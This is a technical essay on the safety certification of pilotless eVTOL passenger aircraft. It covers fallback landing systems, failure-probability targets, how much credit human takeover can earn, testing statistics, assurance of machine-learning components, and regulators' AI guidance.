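| Hover for one minute and find it blocked | 4 |
| Fly 5 km to another site | 2 |
| Hover for one minute while landing | 4 |
| Total | 14 |

If the first site were certain to be free, the aircraft would need only an 8-minute reserve. Allowing for one blocked site raises the reserve by 75%, not counting the climb away from it. The full reserve would otherwise provide 35 km of range, so the operator has to accept shorter trips or a heavier battery.

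An EH216-S with a quarter of its battery left after 25 minutes can fly for about 8 more minutes at the same rate of power use. A nearly empty battery is also less able to deliver high power, which the aircraft needs most in the final hover. The fallback must therefore begin while the battery still has plenty of charge, and its monitor must check the energy needed to reach a landing site as well as the risk of a collision.

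### Keeping the backup separate

The fallback also needs the aircraft's position. The FAA explains that if Autoland loses GPS, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. An aeroplane with hours of fuel may be able to wait, but an eVTOL with 8 minutes of battery cannot, so it needs another way to find the pad and measure its height, such as cameras or lidar.

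Those sensors should not share a fault with the main system. If the monitor and the complex controller use the same height sensor and it reads 50 m too high, the monitor detects no danger and the backup never takes over. The AW169 helicopter's independent check on its descent avoids this problem.

Autoland is a backup for the pilot, but Franklin notes that it needs Garmin's avionics and automatic flight control system to be working. That is reasonable when the likely problem is a sick pilot. In a pilotless aircraft, the likely problem is a failure of the automation, so a fallback that runs on the same computers may fail too.

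Even a small share of faults that disable both the main automation and the fallback matters, as it does with faults that also cut the command link. The cause could be a shared power supply or the same programming error in both systems. Suppose the main automation fails once in 10,000 flights and the fallback once in 100 uses. If 5% of the main automation's failures also disable the fallback, a double failure is about six times as likely as it would be if the failures were unrelated.

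The rotors and batteries cannot be separated in this way because every controller depends on them. No software can save an aircraft that has lost all its thrust, so designers have to make that loss very unlikely by using several motors and separate battery packs. They can also add a parachute for when the aircraft is high enough to use one.

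## Certifying an aircraft that relies on takeover

Before a regulator issues a type certificate, it has to judge the design safe enough, based on very little flight experience. Much of the evidence comes from a safety assessment, in which engineers list what could go wrong with the aircraft's systems, grade each problem by its consequences, and show that the worst problems will be extremely rare. If the design relies on takeover, the assessment has to include the person who takes over, and nobody has a reliable failure rate for people.

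### Severity classes and probability targets

The items on the list are called failure conditions. Each describes an effect, such as "loss of all lift", whatever the cause, so a dead battery and a crashed computer can lead to the same one. ANAC's *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), a proposal from Brazil's aviation agency for aircraft with two to six passenger seats, sets a maximum probability for each class of severity:

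| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; passengers feel discomfort | 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | C |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their tasks accurately; serious injuries or one passenger death | 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) | B |
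| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft; several deaths | 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) | A |

The catastrophic target is looser than it sounds because it applies to each failure condition separately. A fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year takes a century to reach 100 million hours, so it would lose one aircraft per century to a single failure condition at the limit. With 100 such conditions, all at the limit, it would lose one every year.

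The last column covers mistakes in the design. Engineers can use tests and service records to estimate how often a motor fails, but a programming error is present from the first flight and has no comparable rate. Regulators therefore set a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check a system. Level A requires more checks by people independent of the developers than level B does. ANAC estimated the extra cost at 5 to 10% and thought it worthwhile for aircraft this complex.

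The probability targets come from a short calculation:

target per condition = tolerable accident rate × share caused by systems ÷ number of catastrophic conditions

For airliners, the traditional calculation starts with one serious accident per million flight hours, takes the 10% share attributed to systems, and divides it among 100 catastrophic conditions. The result is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition. ANAC kept the 10% share and the 100 conditions but allowed ten accidents per million hours, which gives 10⁻⁸.

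These are very round numbers. ANAC found only two to five fatal accidents per million hours among comparable commercial flights in Brazil and the United States. Using that range would have made the target two to five times stricter. ANAC also assumed 100 catastrophic conditions although it expected fewer, which made the target stricter than it would otherwise have been.

The 10% share is the least reliable input for a self-flying aircraft. It comes from aircraft with pilots, in which piloting errors, poor judgment, weather and operational problems cause most accidents. Once software handles the lookout and the choice of whether to fly around a storm, errors in those tasks become design faults, often even though no part has failed.

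### One in a billion or one in 100 million

EASA and the FAA disagree about the target for catastrophic failures. *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA (SC-VTOL + MOC)* (2024), which contains EASA's special condition for VTOL aircraft and the accepted means of compliance, sets out two categories. Aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas belong to Category Enhanced and must meet 10⁻⁹, the same target as airliners. Private aircraft that stay away from congested areas can use Category Basic, which has less stringent targets.

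According to AVweb's *EASA Issues First eVTOL Certification Rules*, an aircraft in the Basic category must be able to make a controlled emergency landing after a failure, while one in the Enhanced category must be able to reach its destination or an alternative landing site.

The Air Current reports that the FAA has held aircraft like Joby's to 10⁻⁸. The FAA accepts less stringent standards for smaller aircraft, partly so that certification costs do not keep safety-enhancing technology out of them. ANAC attributes part of the disagreement to different rules for helicopters. Europe mostly restricts commercial helicopter flights over cities to multi-engine aircraft that meet the strictest performance standards, while Brazil and the United States allow single-engine helicopters there and consider their record acceptable.

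| Standard | Catastrophic target per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, VTOL Category Enhanced | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| FAA, powered-lift carrying passengers for hire (2024 draft) | 10⁻⁸ | B |
| ANAC, powered-lift with two to six passengers (2025 proposal) | 10⁻⁸ | A |
| FAA, small conventional aeroplanes | 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸, depending on weight | C or B |

The draft policy that the FAA (2024) put out for comment counted private use among the purposes of powered-lift, and it set easier targets for aircraft that did not carry passengers for hire. ANAC had no data to support a tenfold relaxation for private flights. The FAA dropped the easier targets for private use from its final policy, issued in mid-2026. The Air Current reports that the final policy has four certification levels, which depend only on passenger seats and gross weight.

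ANAC's proposed levels are based on the number of passenger seats. A self-flying two-seater has one passenger seat with a pilot on board and two without. Removing the pilot therefore moves it from Level 1 (up to one passenger) to Level 2 (two to six), which could subject the same airframe to a stricter standard.

None of these targets was written for a pilotless passenger aircraft. According to a VTOL safety document on GlobalSpec, the first issue of EASA's special condition assumes a flight crew on board. The FAA's *Type Certification—Powered-lift* (July 2025) provides ready-made criteria for battery-powered designs with up to six passenger seats, but the agency can add others for an unusual design. *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026), a report for the FAA's technical centre, proposes rules for aircraft with two levels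 of automation and a pilot on the ground. The FAA has not adopted them.

### How much credit a human can earn

If a person can recover from some of the automation's failures, the accident rate is

accident rate = rate of automation failures × chance that the human fails to recover

If automation fails once in 100,000 hours and the occupant fails to recover one time in ten, the accident rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one accident per million hours. That is a thousand times higher than EASA's target for Category Enhanced. For an aircraft with the same automation to meet the target, the occupant could fail to recover only once in 10,000 emergencies.

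| How often the human fails to recover | Automation failures allowed under a 10⁻⁸ target | Under a 10⁻⁹ target |
|---|---|---|
| Always, or no human | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| 1 time in 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 time in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

An owner who was reading when the alarm sounded would do well to recover the aircraft nine times out of ten. Even that rate would allow the automation to fail only ten times as often as it could with no one to take over. The manufacturer would still have to build extremely reliable automation, and would also have to train the owner and keep them alert.

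This credit is also limited because, close to the ground, the occupant has too little time to recover from many faults, however skilled they are. If 5% of the automation's failures happen there, the occupant fails in at least 5% of cases. Even an occupant who never made a mistake at height would justify relaxing the requirement only twentyfold. The share of failures near the ground may be higher than the time spent there suggests, because motors and batteries work hardest during take-off and landing.

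The multiplication also leaves out the accidents that people cause. If an occupant takes over unnecessarily once every 1,000 hours and crashes on one in 10,000 of those occasions, that adds 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, which alone is a hundred times EASA's target.

Conventional assessments usually account for crew action by judgment instead of multiplying by a human error rate. If the warning is clear and the response is well within an ordinary crew's ability, engineers can assume that the crew will respond. They cannot assume this if the response takes exceptional skill. ANAC points out that indirect controls may prevent a pilot from using such skill in some extreme failures, which assessments usually treat as catastrophic.

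This all-or-nothing judgment can matter more than any later calculation because it decides the severity class. Suppose that software sometimes commands an unwanted descent. If nobody stops it, the aircraft crashes, so the failure is catastrophic and ANAC's limit is 10⁻⁸. If the manufacturer persuades the regulator that the occupant will always press a "hold" button, the same failure might count as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and a lower assurance level for the software. The limit is then 1,000 times looser, which is justified only if the occupant fails in no more than one in 1,000 emergencies. Such assumptions can turn out badly, as happened with the four seconds that regulators allowed 737 MAX pilots to respond.

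### When one cause defeats both

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the second is the chance that the human fails given that this particular failure has happened. A rate measured in ordinary drills can be far too low, because automation tends to fail in difficult conditions.

For example, suppose 80% of failures happen in cloud or strong gusts, where 50% of occupants fail to recover, and 20% happen in calm, clear weather, where 5% fail to recover. The true rate of failed recoveries is 41%, but a manufacturer that ran all its trials in simulated calm, clear weather would report 5%.

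In the worst cases, whatever causes the automation to fail also stops the human from taking over safely. A faulty height sensor can mislead both if they rely on it. Smoke from a battery fire can damage wiring and stop the occupant from seeing the screen. A power failure can disable the flight computer, the alarm and the takeover button together.

If a share *c* of the automation's failures also defeats the human, the formula becomes

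accident rate = rate of automation failures × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × chance of human failure in the other cases]

If the automation fails once in 100,000 hours and a highly skilled occupant fails once in 10,000 emergencies, multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If 1% of automation failures have a cause that also defeats the occupant, the rate rises to about 10⁻⁷. Almost all of that comes from the shared causes, so further training for the occupant would achieve very little, and the money would be better spent on a separate sensor.

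Engineers already use common mode analysis to look for such causes within the machine. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation equipment standards, produced *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025) to support EASA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. The guidance covers the motors and other equipment that keep an eVTOL in the air, and addresses both the same error in several supposedly separate parts and failures that cascade from one part to the next. An applicant relying on takeover would have to extend this analysis to the person taking over, by tracing everything that person sees, hears and touches back to its sensors and power supply.

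### How many trials it takes

A manufacturer could measure the human failure rate directly by surprising people with simulated aircraft failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above *p* with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%.

If people fail 1% of takeovers, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 299. So 299 takeovers without a failure support only the claim that people fail no more than 1% of the time. If one participant fails, the manufacturer needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim.

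| Claimed human failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the claimed rate. If each trial takes an hour, a simulator used for 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years to complete the trials in the last row.

The trials must also resemble real use. Someone who has already had one failure in the simulator expects another, so each participant can be surprised only once. If 30 people do ten trials each, the result is 30 surprise trials rather than 300. The participants should also be as old, tired, distracted and out of practice as real customers, and company employees who volunteer on a weekday morning probably won't be.

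The same arithmetic applies to the aircraft. Because powered-lift aircraft lack a service record, the FAA expects to require at least 300 hours of flying to show that the systems work reliably, although ground tests can replace some of it. Three hundred hours without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is no more than about one per 100 hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need three years (300,000 hours) without a failure to show a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 30,000 years to show 10⁻⁹.

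Manufacturers combine parts to reach failure rates too low to test directly. Two independent computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can therefore test each computer to a modest standard and argue that nothing connects their failures. They can't make a human backup more reliable in the same way by adding a second occupant, who would be looking at the same screen and might well wait for the first to act.

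### Why tracing the code is not enough

Software does not wear out, so aviation relies on a disciplined process to keep errors out of it. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code. According to ANAC, the highest assurance level also requires testing the individual conditions behind each decision in the program and checking that the compiler, which translates the code for the computer, has not added anything unverified.

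This works when the behaviour is in the code. In machine learning, the behaviour depends mostly on numbers that the software derives from examples. The code of a neural network that looks for people on a landing pad, for instance, mainly multiplies and adds. The same lines run for every picture, so a handful of pictures might exercise nearly all of them. An engineer could trace and test every line and still not know whether the network will detect a child in a dark coat at dusk, because that depends on perhaps millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

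The requirements are also difficult to write, because nobody can define "a person" as a pattern of pixels. The training pictures in effect become part of the specification. If none of them shows a snow-covered landing pad, the specification has a gap that no review of the code will reveal.

The evidence must therefore come largely from the data. The developer specifies the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the examples cover them, and tests the network on pictures it was not trained on. These tests face the same statistical limit as trials with people. To support a claim of one missed person in 100,000 landings, a developer needs about 300,000 independent landings with someone on the pad. A thousand video frames from one descent count as little more than one example.

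Run-time assurance, in which a simpler, verified system can overrule the network, reduces how much the developer has to prove about the network. A human backup may help less than it appears to, because glare or snow that obscures the pad from the camera can also hide it from the occupant.

### What regulators have written about machine learning

EASA's 2024 guidance for developers sorts AI by how the work is divided between the software and a person. The examples here apply its levels to an eVTOL:

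| EASA level | Relationship with the human | Possible eVTOL example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The software informs or advises a person | Highlighting possible landing sites on a screen |
| 2: human–AI teaming | The software and a person share the task, and the person can step in | Planning a diversion with the pilot and then flying it |
| 3: advanced automation | The software decides and acts, with a human safeguard or with none | Flying a whole trip with nobody monitoring |

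In November 2025 EASA followed this with its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It set out what developers of machine-learning systems would have to show about their data, training and testing, how people work with the system, and ethics. The proposal covered Levels 1 and 2, but a self-flying aircraft whose rider may sleep belongs at Level 3, so its maker would not have a complete route to approval. A maker that keeps an attentive pilot could try to stay within Level 2, but would need evidence that the pilot stays attentive.

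The first version of the FAA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, published in 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A regulator can assess a fixed network once, but a network that keeps changing may soon differ from the version the regulator approved. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because that obscures which people and companies are responsible. This warning is hard to reconcile with the ASTM committee's suggestion that the law could let a certified automated system be the pilot in command. The roadmap describes the FAA's plans and is not a means of compliance, so a manufacturer cannot certify an aircraft by following it.

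A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, the US-based engineering society behind the driving-automation levels, is responsible for the detailed engineering method. Its standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, extends the usual development process to machine learning, with steps for specifying data, training a model and checking the result on the aircraft's own computer. It covers systems that finish learning before they enter service. The committee was still working on the standard when EASA made its 2025 proposal. Developers could use a finished standard to gather evidence, but a regulator would still have to accept the standard and decide how much evidence is enough.

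The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems, but this requirement applies to aircraft only indirectly. Civil aviation remains under its own safety law, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. Aircraft makers therefore have to comply with the rules that EASA and the Commission write. EASA designed its 2025 proposal with the Act's requirements in mind.

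That indirect route is useful because the Act describes a stop button or similar procedure that brings a system to a halt in a safe state, and an aircraft in mid-air has no such state. Aviation rules can define "stop" as landing at the nearest suitable site. They could also allow a fallback that nobody can override close to the ground, where interrupting it would be more dangerous than letting it finish.

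### Causes that have no failure rate

An accident can happen even when every part works. For example, a controller might clear one aircraft into the path of another because nobody reported that the second had left its route. Calculations based on component failures tend to miss such accidents.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as a problem of control. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the people, organisations and machines as a set of control loops and ask how each instruction could be unsafe. An instruction can be unsafe if it is not given, is wrong or unnecessary, comes too early or too late, or continues for too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for the causes, including why a person might have thought the action was safe.

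*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to flights between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. The team worked with the CAA, aircraft operators, manufacturers, air traffic services, landing-site operators and helicopter pilots. The analysis covered everything from licensing the landing sites to touchdown and found 317 unsafe control actions. The team traced the 110 most important to 377 causal factors.

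Many of these causes were human or organisational. Procedures that had deteriorated over the years might lead an overloaded maintenance team to release an aircraft without adequate checks, or the regulator to license a landing site after a poor risk assessment. A controller might misread airspace data because of an unclear display. None of these has a probability per flight hour that an engineer could look up, and several could undermine the machine and its human backup at once.

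The team narrowed its recommendations to 124 high-priority requirements and found that 56 of them were missing from existing rules, policies or procedures. Of those 56 gaps, 27 also affect today's helicopters, so they are not specific to new technology.

These counts don't measure risk, because a more detailed diagram would have raised all of them. Elizebeth and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts. Experts gave quite different scores to the same unsafe action, and in some reviews one person represented a whole group. The study assumed a pilot on board and no autonomous flight, and it did not examine what happens inside the aircraft, so it has no findings about takeover from automation.

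But the same questions work well for takeover. Here they are for a rider with a "hold" button:

| How the action goes wrong | Example | Possible organisational cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The rider does not press "hold" during an unplanned descent | The sales brochure promised that riders could sleep |
| Needless | The rider stops a normal landing and hovers over the pad while the battery drains | Training showed failures but never an ordinary steep descent |
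| Too late | The rider waits for a supervisor to answer first | The operator's instructions put calling before acting |
| Too short | The rider cancels "hold" while people are still on the pad | A software update changed the screen after the rider's training |

A simulator trial might catch the second of these but would probably miss the first and the last, because the participants would have just finished training and would not have been sold the aircraft.

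### What an applicant would have to show

No regulator has published a single checklist for a passenger aircraft that relies on an untrained or lightly trained person to take over. From the targets, the arithmetic and the usual practice of safety assessment, an applicant would have to show at least the following:

1. A list of every failure that needs a human response, with the time available at each height and speed. The automation must handle all the others alone.
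2. The severity class of each of those failures if nobody responds, next to the class the applicant wants with a human response, so that the regulator can see how much depends on the person.
3. A measured rate of successful takeover for people like the eventual customers, each facing one genuine surprise, in the conditions where the automation is most likely to fail.
4. An analysis of shared causes that covers the alarm, the display, the takeover control and the occupant's own ability to see, breathe and move.
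5. The rate of needless and mistaken takeovers, and what the aircraft does to make them harmless.
6. A way to make sure on every flight that the person is trained, awake, sober and within reach of the controls. Without one, the assessment should assume that nobody will respond.
7. For any machine-learning component, the conditions it was designed for, evidence that its data cover them, results on data kept out of training, and a response when the aircraft meets something outside them.
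8. A safe landing when the alarm goes unanswered, using sensors, computers and power that the original failure leaves intact.
9. A named organisation that records every takeover in service, compares the results with the rate it claimed, and stops the flights if people turn out to do worse.
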